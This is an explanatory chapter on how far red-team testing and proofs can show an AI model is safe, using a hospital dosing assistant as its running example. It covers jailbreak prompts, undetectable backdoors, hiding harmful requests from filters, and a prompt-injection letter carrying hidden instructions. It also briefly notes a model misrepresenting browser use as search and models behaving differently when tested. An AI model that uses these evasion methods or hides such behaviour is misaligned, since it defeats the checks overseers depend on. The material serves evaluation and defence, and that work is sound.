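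### The highest rate that a clean test leaves open

Let $p$ be the chance that the assistant's answer to a randomly chosen question is a violation. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$, as in the random search that found no universal jailbreaks. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

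$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the true rate were above $p_{\max}$, more than 95% of such tests would have turned up at least one violation, so $p_{\max}$ is the 95% upper confidence bound. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, which gives the shortcut

$$p_{\max}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 520 clean trials, the exact bound is 0.57%, or one answer in 174, and the shortcut gives 0.58%. If a national network of hospitals adopted the assistant and it answered 100,000 questions a day, a rate of 0.57% would mean about 570 violations a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 520 clean answers are not enough to tell.

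Lowering the bound to 100 violations a day takes about 3,000 trials without a violation, and lowering it to one a day takes about 300,000. A pharmacist checking one answer a minute for eight hours a day would need 625 working days to read 300,000 answers. The hospital would have to use an automated judge, and the calculation holds only if the judge misses no violations.

The 95% confidence level doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test. The 95% level is a convention. At 99% confidence, the shortcut becomes 4.6/n and the bound rises to 0.88%.

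If the testers had found one violation in 520 answers, the same method would have put the upper bound at about 0.91%. For estimating the rate, one failure is therefore not much worse than none, though it gives the hospital something to repair. Two violations would raise the bound to 1.2%, but the observed rate of 0.38% would still round to "0%". *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that a published 0% with no denominator or rounding rule doesn't establish that there were no failures.

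### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

A confidence bound leaves out prior beliefs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, brings them in by comparing two possible failure rates and asking how strongly a clean result favours the lower one. If the higher rate is $p_u$ and the lower is $p_s$, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}.$$

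Multiplying the earlier odds of the higher rate by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds.

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its assistant fails once in 1,000 answers or once in 2,000. An assistant with the higher failure rate would answer 520 questions without failing 59.4% of the time, and one with the lower rate would do so 77.1% of the time. A test of 520 questions without failures therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. If the hospital had thought the two rates equally likely before the test, it should now put the chance of the higher one at 44%.

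Kaur also compares finding no failures with finding exactly one. The table gives both factors for 520 trials, calculated with Kaur's formulas. In each row, the lower rate is half the higher one.

| Higher rate | A clean result favours | One failure in 520 favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | the lower rate, by 13.7 | the lower rate, by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | the lower rate, by 3.7 | the lower rate, by 1.8 |
| 0.2% | the lower rate, by 1.7 | the higher rate, by 1.2 |
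| 0.1% | the lower rate, by 1.3 | the higher rate, by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | the lower rate, by 1.03 | the higher rate, by 1.9 |

According to Kaur, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the higher rate is above 0.133%, and weaker evidence below that. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is easy to misread because a single failure can also favour the lower rate. In Kaur's main example, an assistant that fails 1% of the time should produce about five violations in 520 answers, and one that fails half as often should produce between two and three, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. The two results point in opposite directions only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that points the other way only in the narrow band from 0.133% to 0.27%.

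These factors also depend heavily on the choice to compare each rate with half that rate. Kaur chose this comparison because claims to have halved a failure rate are common in safety reports. Suppose the hospital wants enough clean trials to shift the odds by a factor of 100 against a failure rate of 0.1%. It needs about 4,600 trials if the alternative is an assistant that never fails, 9,204 if the alternative is a rate of 0.05%, and about 46,000 if it is 0.09%. The extra trials needed to distinguish such similar rates are usually not worth the money.

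Kaur concludes that 520 prompts are enough to test for harms that occur about 1% of the time. A test without failures is good evidence against a rate of 1%, but it doesn't show that the actual rate is acceptable. In the comparison at 1%, the "safe" assistant still fails 0.5% of the time, which would mean 500 violations a day across the hospital network. The hospital should first decide what rate it could accept, then compare that with the rate it fears.

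### How often a flawed system passes

Kaur also calculates how often a system with failure rate $p$ would pass a test of $n$ trials without a violation, and calls this the false-certification probability. It equals $(1-p)^n$, and the figures below agree with that formula.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
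| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

An assistant that breaks its rule once in 1,000 answers would pass the hospital's test 59% of the time. The chance that an assistant is flawed after passing is a different figure, because it also depends on how many assistants were flawed before the test. If the hospital's repairs nearly always work, most assistants that pass will be fine.

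The eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed had between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven were large enough that a system with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. None was large enough to do the same for a 0.1% failure rate, which takes 2,995 prompts. Public benchmarks of this size are therefore useful for detecting common failures, such as rudeness, but nearly useless for detecting failures that would be intolerable even once in 10,000 answers. The sets were built for different purposes (one mostly measures over-refusal), so this comparison covers their size and not their quality.

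### From the cost of a mistake to the size of the test

How strong the evidence has to be depends on what a mistake would cost. The hospital could release a dangerous assistant, or it could delay a good one for no reason. Let $L$ be the cost of the first mistake divided by the cost of the second, and let $O_0$ be the odds, before the test, that the assistant is dangerous. Releasing it has the lower expected cost when the odds after the test are below $1/L$. Since a clean test multiplies the odds by $\Lambda_0$, it justifies release if

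$$\Lambda_0 \le \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

Suppose the hospital thinks that releasing a dangerous assistant would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the assistant is as likely to be dangerous as safe. It then needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less to justify release. If a safe assistant fails half as often as a dangerous one, reaching that ratio takes 915 trials without a failure for a dangerous rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

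The prior odds matter less than one might expect. If the hospital starts out 9 to 1 confident that its assistant is safe, it needs about 4,800 clean trials at a failure rate of 0.1% instead of 9,204. If earlier failures have led it to think the assistant is four times as likely to be dangerous as safe, it needs about 12,000. Multiplying the harm from a bad release by another 100 only doubles the 9,204, because the number of trials grows with the logarithm of the harm. But the number of trials is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so guarding against a rate one tenth as high takes ten times as many.

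This is why passive testing is not enough for catastrophic harms. When a single failure could be disastrous, even a very low failure rate is unacceptable, and passive testing can't distinguish well between very low rates. Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative limit on what a developer can run. If none of them fails, the result shifts the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two when the given rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For such harms, developers need stronger tests or a different kind of evidence.

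The formula also makes disagreements about release easier to locate. A developer and a regulator with the same clean result can disagree about the odds beforehand, how bad a failure would be, or what failure rate would be dangerous. They should settle these numbers before the test, because a developer that picks them afterwards can usually find a combination that justifies release.

### What counts as a trial

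All of these calculations assume independent trials, but the hospital's 520 questions may not be independent. Suppose the testers wrote ten wordings of a question for each of 52 drugs. If the assistant has the wrong limit for a drug, it will probably fail on several of the ten wordings, and if it has the right limit, it will probably pass them all. The questions would then provide less information than 520 unrelated ones.

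Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If questions come in groups of $m$ and the correlation between results within a group is $\rho$, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the hospital's 520 questions give about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to 1.1%. If every wording of a question about the same drug always gave the same result, the hospital would have only 52 independent trials and a bound of 5.6%. Kaur notes that this correction is approximate and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

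Either way, the hospital has to get $\rho$ from other data, since a test with no failures can't show whether failures cluster. The transcripts from its first search would be a reasonable source. If failures clustered by drug before the repair, they probably still do.

Sampling several answers to each question creates a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic drew five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts had produced an answer worse than a standard refusal. With 95% confidence, the share of prompts that can produce such an answer is between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and the share of those that are bad can't be calculated from these figures. For one of the four prompts, about half of the answers were bad.

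A test with one answer per question gives little evidence of how many questions would produce a failure after repeated attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When they took only Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% produced at least one. Small changes in wording could also greatly change the risk. One request had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of producing a harmful answer, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings had a 28% chance. Even 10,000 harmless answers to one wording can therefore be poor evidence that a different wording is safe.

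The largest developers often publish results in units that don't fit the 3/n formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* examined reports of zero or nearly zero failures. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and in a Google report the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the task's difficulty. None of these counts can be treated as a number of independent trials in the formula.

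The largest overcount comes from adaptive attacks. When an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial because it follows one line of thought. A second independent trial requires another tester to start from the beginning without seeing the first tester's notes. By this standard, the 198,000 queries that paid testers sent to the final version of Anthropic's filters amount to far fewer than 198,000 independent trials. If five independent campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the chance that a sixth succeeds is still 45%.

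### Testing the testers

That 45% makes expert campaigns look worthless, but one campaign can be much stronger evidence than one prompt. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign finds a violation in a dangerous system, and $q_0$ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

Kaur illustrates this with invented figures. If campaigns break 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a campaign is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against a dangerous one. Getting equally strong evidence from single prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure by the system, if its failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. But if campaigns break 90% of dangerous systems and 85% of acceptable ones, a campaign is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable system. A high attack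 success rate therefore doesn't make a method good at telling safe systems from dangerous ones.

To use this formula, the hospital has to know $q_1$, which it can learn only by attacking a system it knows to be dangerous. Experimenters call such a system a positive control, and the faulty copy the hospital kept for checking its testers can serve as one. If nine of ten testers working separately break it, $q_1$ is probably high, although with only ten campaigns the plausible range runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If only two break it, a failed campaign against the repaired assistant would favour safety by a factor of 1.25 at most, and the hospital should look for better testers before running more tests.

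Fixed sets of questions need a control too. If the 520 questions also produce no violations in the faulty copy, they don't test for that fault, and the bound of 0.57% applies only to questions that don't trigger it.

In the random search by Timm and colleagues, Grok 4.5 served as a rough control. The same 1,000 combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the attacks and the judge worked. This shows that the search can break a weakly defended model, but not how likely it is to find the last remaining vulnerability in a well-defended one.

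The same problem limits any positive control. A copy with an obvious fault will give a high $q_1$ that doesn't apply to subtler faults, so the hospital should plant several faults, including some it expects to be hard to find. $q_0$ is harder to measure, because that requires a system already known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using a cautious upper limit for $q_0$, which makes a failed campaign weaker evidence. If the assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test, results from the control will overstate what the testers can find.

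### Test questions and real questions

The upper bound applies only to the population of questions that the hospital sampled from. If the testers wrote all 520 questions in clear English about one adult, the bound doesn't cover a parent who writes in broken English about two children and three medicines. The assistant could fail on every such message and still pass the test. Unless there is reason to think that the test questions resemble the real ones, a test without failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

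Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of test prompts, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a scale of text similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another but only about 0.06 against the real messages. This is a good reason not to treat the two sets as a sample of everyday use, which they were not designed to be. The prompts may still resemble the messages of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

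Developers can avoid much of the problem by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026), OpenAI announced that it had begun doing this before releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated judges then look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the same judges check the predictions against real traffic.

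In 13 cases, a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases. Prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had made earlier models misbehave did so in only seven, about as often as a coin toss would. A test set of hard cases can therefore be a poor guide to whether users will see more or fewer failures, even if it is excellent for finding them.

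The predicted rates were less impressive. Williams and colleagues found that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. The worst forecast, for using the web browser as a calculator and misrepresenting this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted this behaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and later found it in 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

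Replaying a million conversations is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in ten million, as Williams and colleagues note. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. Replay also doesn't show how an attacker would respond to the new model, because the users' messages were written to the old one.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Ordinary samples reflect real use but contain too few rare failures, while attacks find failures without showing how common they are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to find rare failures and estimate their probability. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, generates similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions kept at each stage shows how rare the remaining behaviour is. If each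 of three stages keeps the worst tenth, the remaining prompts represent one thousandth of the original distribution.

Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. The method needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, like length, because it works up through increasing levels of that behaviour. The starting prompts were artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary, and the team warns against reading the results as rates in real use. A hospital could use the method to compare two assistants, but not to predict how many patients would get a bad answer.

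*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead forecasts the worst inputs from less bad ones. An ordinary test counts both a failed attack and a harmless question as zero, but the attack might produce a violation once in a thousand answers and the question once in a billion. Measuring these elicitation probabilities shows how close each input came to causing a failure.

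The method looks at how the highest probability grows as the number of inputs increases. Suppose that one of the hospital's questions in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, one question in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. The hospital would have good reason to expect violations at 100,000 questions a day, even though it might never have seen one in testing.

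Jones and colleagues do this with a score for each input,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

where $p$ is its elicitation probability. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of inputs that score above $\psi$, they assume that for high scores

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of inputs. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict the height of a once-in-a-century flood, gives some reason to expect a straight line for many kinds of data, though not all.

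The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

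An error of a factor of ten either way is large, but the forecasts may still be accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million problem from a daily one. In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. But a real harmful answer can take many forms, so in a smaller experiment they sampled hundreds of answers to each request and checked them for useful instructions. Their forecasts of whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases.

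The method assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the real ones, and that attackers don't adjust their requests in response to the model. Jones and colleagues state both assumptions but didn't test what happens when they don't hold. The second is more serious for adversarial testing, because an attacker who adapts isn't drawing at random from a fixed set of requests, so a forecast based on earlier attacks may not apply to later ones. The largest deployment they simulated was also at most a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of messages.

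Later tests have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition needs. They sampled from a distribution in which such answers are more common, then corrected for the difference. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 requests, they predicted the worst cases in the other 70% quite accurately. But the test was easy, because the unseen part was only about twice as large as the measured part. The requests were also all rewordings of 309 originals and were split at random, so versions of the same request would usually have been in both parts.

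In a harder test, described in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real messages to chatbots that had been marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried. The typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear relation to model size.

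Those figures come from the worst deployment size for each model and from test sets of only 44 messages, whereas Jones and colleagues had used at least 100. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to 5,000 messages and extended it only tenfold, and the forecasts for four of five measures were too high on average. Larger tests and shorter extrapolations help, but the direction of the error varied between measures, so the hospital couldn't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

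Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons the forecast can be too low. The scores may curve upwards beyond the tested range, so that a straight line underestimates them, or the real traffic may contain a rare kind of input that the test missed. Suppose one patient question in 5,000 concerns a drug whose licensed maximum dose has just changed. A test of 1,000 questions has an 82% chance of including none of these, but the hospital network would receive about 20 a day. If the test missed them, its highest scores would all come from questions about other drugs and give no hint of the problem. A better way of extrapolating the scores can help with the first problem, but no statistical method can extrapolate to a kind of question that is missing from its data.

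They suggest changing the model instead, by training it until forecasts from small samples become accurate. On the toxic messages, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about three while barely changing the model. The training needs safeguards. In one run without them, the forecasts improved partly because the model became worse. Its highest chance of revealing a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%, which made its failures easier to predict.

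If the ten highest elicitation probabilities rise steeply enough to forecast a violation in the first week, the hospital should delay the release and repair the assistant, even if none of the 520 answers contained a violation. A forecast of low risk should carry much less weight, because the sample may have missed the dangerous questions.

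## What can be proved instead of tested

A proof holds for every input that meets its assumptions, including inputs nobody has tested. But some of the best-known theorems about AI systems rule out certain guarantees, and the guarantees researchers have proved usually cover less than a hospital would want. How much each theorem matters depends on whether its assumptions hold for a real system.

### Behaviours that training leaves behind

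Safety training makes bad answers rarer. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, hostile prompts can still produce bad answers, however rare training has made them.

They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness, and treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

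$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

$P_-$ writes badly, $P_+$ writes well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed anything. The theorem assumes that $\alpha$ is above zero and that the bad source's average score stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$ whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable, so that each sentence from the bad source is on average $e^\beta$ times likelier under that source than under the good one, or more. Then, for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, with a length in sentences of

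$$n=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right).$$

The proof applies Bayes' rule. The model continues a text in the manner of whichever source probably wrote it so far, and each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies the odds of that source by about $e^\beta$. Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and $\beta$ is 5. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by about 148, so four sentences raise them from one in a million to about 485 to 1. Training that makes $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller lengthens the prompt needed by only 1.4 sentences. Drawing sixteen answers and keeping the best, as Ganguli and colleagues did, lengthens it by about half a sentence.

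Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable views and used that as the bad source. About three sentences of the copy's text made the original model express such views too, which is close to what the theory predicted. The copy is only a stand-in for the real bad source, and the model is old.

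The theorem's most doubtful assumption is that a model is a mixture of good and bad sources of text. Standard language models give every possible text some probability, so training never removes a behaviour completely, but that alone doesn't produce a bad source that stays bad after every prompt. A model that has learned to respond to a run of reckless text with a refusal isn't continuing the text in the same manner, and it may not divide into such sources. The theorem is a good explanation of why many jailbreaks work, but it doesn't prove that every model can be jailbroken. It also covers only the model, not the safeguards around it. Limiting the length of prompts could help, as Wolf and colleagues point out, and so could a separate program that checks the answers.

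### A backdoor that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company builds in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

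"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a company can hide a backdoor in any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the classifier decides applications, the altered version looks for a valid signature in the least important digits of each application and reverses its decision if it finds one. No efficient algorithm that can only query the classifier will find even one input on which the two versions differ, except with negligible probability, because finding one would mean forging a signature. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Adversarial testing of this classifier would therefore almost certainly miss the backdoor on any realistic budget.

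Someone who could read the classifier's code might notice the signature check, but for some simple learning methods even that access doesn't help. The random Fourier features method, for example, starts by drawing random numbers, and a dishonest company can draw them from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient detector of this pattern, even one given all the weights and training data, could also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be intractable. They proved a similar result for small networks with one hidden layer.

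This limits what an inspector can certify. Suppose some training method always produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. If the method can be backdoored in this way, a dishonest company could deliver a classifier that can be fooled on every input by a small change, and no efficient inspection could distinguish it from an honestly trained one.

None of this implies that honest training creates such backdoors, and the proof for inspectors with full access doesn't extend to large language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat further. If an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on some training examples, the model has to learn the trigger from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it too. In experiments on four language models, triggers that were too hard for the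 defender to learn were also too hard for the attacker to install. But a defender needs examples of the trigger to learn it, and an auditor whose tests found nothing has none. A hospital that buys a model from someone it doesn't trust would do better to control how the model is trained than to test it more thoroughly afterwards.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Filters usually use much less computation than the model they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for any varied enough source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but cannot be solved without a long calculation.

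In the standard puzzle, the solver squares a number many times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by some $n$. With $n=77$, starting from 2 and squaring ten times gives the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Whoever set the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and the setter can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4, so the answer is $2^4=16$. When $n$ is hundreds of digits long, nobody else can find the factors, and as far as anyone knows, a solver without them has to do the squarings one after another.

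In the proof, the attacker encrypts the harmful request with the puzzle's solution and hides it in the random choices used to write an innocent-looking message. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter can't distinguish the message from an innocent one. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes its own key, Ball and colleagues can replace the time-lock puzzles with more basic cryptographic assumptions. Even a filter with much more computing power than the model will then fail.

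They admit that the model in the proof is contrived, since it searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. The theorem therefore shows only that some models can't be protected by filters outside them, which is weaker than their conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe. The worry behind the proof is still realistic, because a large model may well understand a request that a small filter doesn't. This is a reason to prefer filters that can use the model's own understanding. For example, the probe in the final version of Anthropic's filters reads numbers from inside the model, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

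Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem for filters on answers, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies only where harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly discriminates against some customers. They note that building the filter is trivial if anyone can easily tell whether an answer is harmful. An answer that gives a dose of 6 grams when the limit is 4 falls into this easy category.

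### Whether the results of October 2026 change this

Most of these theorems assume that some problem is hard, and in October 2026 AI solved many open problems in theoretical computer science.

| Theorem | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues: hostile prompts | no hard problem, only the mixture |
| Goldwasser and colleagues: testers who can only query | secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues: inspectors with full access | hard lattice problems or, for the small networks, difficulty in finding a hidden cluster in a random graph ("planted clique") |
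| Ball and colleagues: filters faster than the model | time-lock puzzles |
| Ball and colleagues: stronger prompt filters | one-way functions or public-key encryption |

The theorems only need efficient attacks to fail, so even the most threatening-sounding result, OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, doesn't undermine them. The hypothesis had said that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time. The new algorithm is faster than that but still far slower than "efficient". *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, adds that the algorithm doesn't carry over to hard problems in general. It doesn't help in practice either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer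 could store.

OpenAI had released hundreds of other results earlier that month. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of them in theoretical computer science, and none of the titles there is about factoring whole numbers, lattice problems or planted clique. A proof that P equals NP would show that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and all the cryptographic assumptions in the table would then fail. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that the release brought the P versus NP question no closer to an answer.

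The October results therefore do not invalidate the theorems. A large quantum computer is a separate threat because it would break the squaring puzzle. Researchers still disagreed that autumn about whether one could also break lattice problems.

### Certificates for small changes

A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change of a stated kind to an input can alter a model's output. Suppose the hospital lets patients photograph a tablet and has a classifier name it. One method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the name that wins most votes. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning name gets a share $p$ of the votes, no change smaller than

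$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the winner. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. The proof relies on overlap. Changing the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but after a small shift the old and new clouds still mostly coincide, so the vote can't move far.

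With $\sigma=0.5$ and 90% of the votes, $R$ is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. A change of size 0.64 spread evenly across them moves each value by about 0.0016, which is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Tilting the phone changes the picture far more than that. The certificate also guarantees only that the name will stay the same, so if the classifier has mistaken one white tablet for another, it will make the same mistake on every picture within distance $R$. And since the software estimates $p$ from a limited number of copies, there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

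Text is harder to certify. The *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of noise isn't well defined for words. A certificate could instead cover every replacement of, say, two words in a message, but it wouldn't cover a patient who asks the same question in completely different words. It could even require the wrong behaviour, since replacing "husband" with "baby" in a question about painkillers changes only one word but has to change the answer.

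Certificates for complete language models are still rare. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) offers some for generated text and agents' actions, but these protect against tampering with the training data, not against hostile prompts. Tools that prove properties of a network directly from its weights work only on small networks so far, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026).

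### Limits enforced outside the model

It is often easier to prove something about the ordinary software around a model than about the model itself. An agent without permission to send e-mails can't send one, even if someone persuades it to try. That guarantee depends on the permission system and holds for every prompt.

Permissions are too coarse when an agent needs e-mail for its job. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, protects such agents against prompt injection by separating trusted from untrusted text. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads e-mails and web pages and extracts information from them, but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against written rules before taking it.

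Suppose a patient uploads a letter from another clinic and asks the assistant to compare the medicines listed in it with the hospital's records. The letter contains hidden instructions to send those records to a stranger. CaMeL writes the program before anything reads the letter, so the hidden instructions can't add a step to it. If a legitimate step would send the records somewhere the rules forbid, the interpreter stops it. This guarantee holds even if neither model recognises the attack, provided the interpreter works correctly and the rules are right.

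With CaMeL, an agent completed most of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents, but fewer than the same agent completed without protection. CaMeL also leaves several dangers in place. The letter can still give a false dose, and the second model will pass it on. An attacker can corrupt a summary without triggering any forbidden action. CaMeL also treats the user's requests as trusted, so it offers no protection against a patient who is trying to jailbreak the assistant.

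### What a dose table can guarantee

The hospital can enforce its bound with ordinary code. The model fills in a form with the drug, the type of patient, the amount already taken today, and the proposed dose and timing. A program looks up the limits in a table copied from the licences, adds the proposed dose to the amount already taken, and either prints the dose in a fixed sentence or refuses. A dose can reach the patient only through this program, and anyone who reads the code can verify that it never prints an amount above the table's limit for the details on the form. This holds for every possible message, including an attacker's.

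The guarantee holds only if the model can't state doses anywhere else in the answer. Blocking digits there isn't enough, because "take double what the packet says" gives a dose without using any. For a strict guarantee, the hospital would have to restrict the rest of the answer to sentences a pharmacist had approved in advance, which would make the assistant less helpful.

The form can also be wrong. Say an adult has taken 3 grams of the painkiller today, 1 gram of it in a cold remedy, and asks about another 1.5 grams. If the form includes everything, the program calculates a total of 4.5 grams and rejects the dose, because the limit is 4. If the model leaves out the cold remedy, the total is 3.5 grams and the program approves the dose. The program has then worked as proved, but the patient has still received dangerous advice. Even if the form is correct, a dose within the limit may be wrong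 for someone with liver disease, and the program can't judge whether the patient needs a painkiller at all.

The guarantee is still useful because testers no longer need to search for arguments that persuade the assistant to approve 6 grams a day. They can concentrate on messages that lead it to fill in the form wrongly.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to powerful AI systems in general. A guaranteed-safe system has three parts: a mathematical specification of acceptable effects, a world model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of harm. In the hospital's case, the table is the specification, the form is a very crude world model, and the program's check is the verifier.

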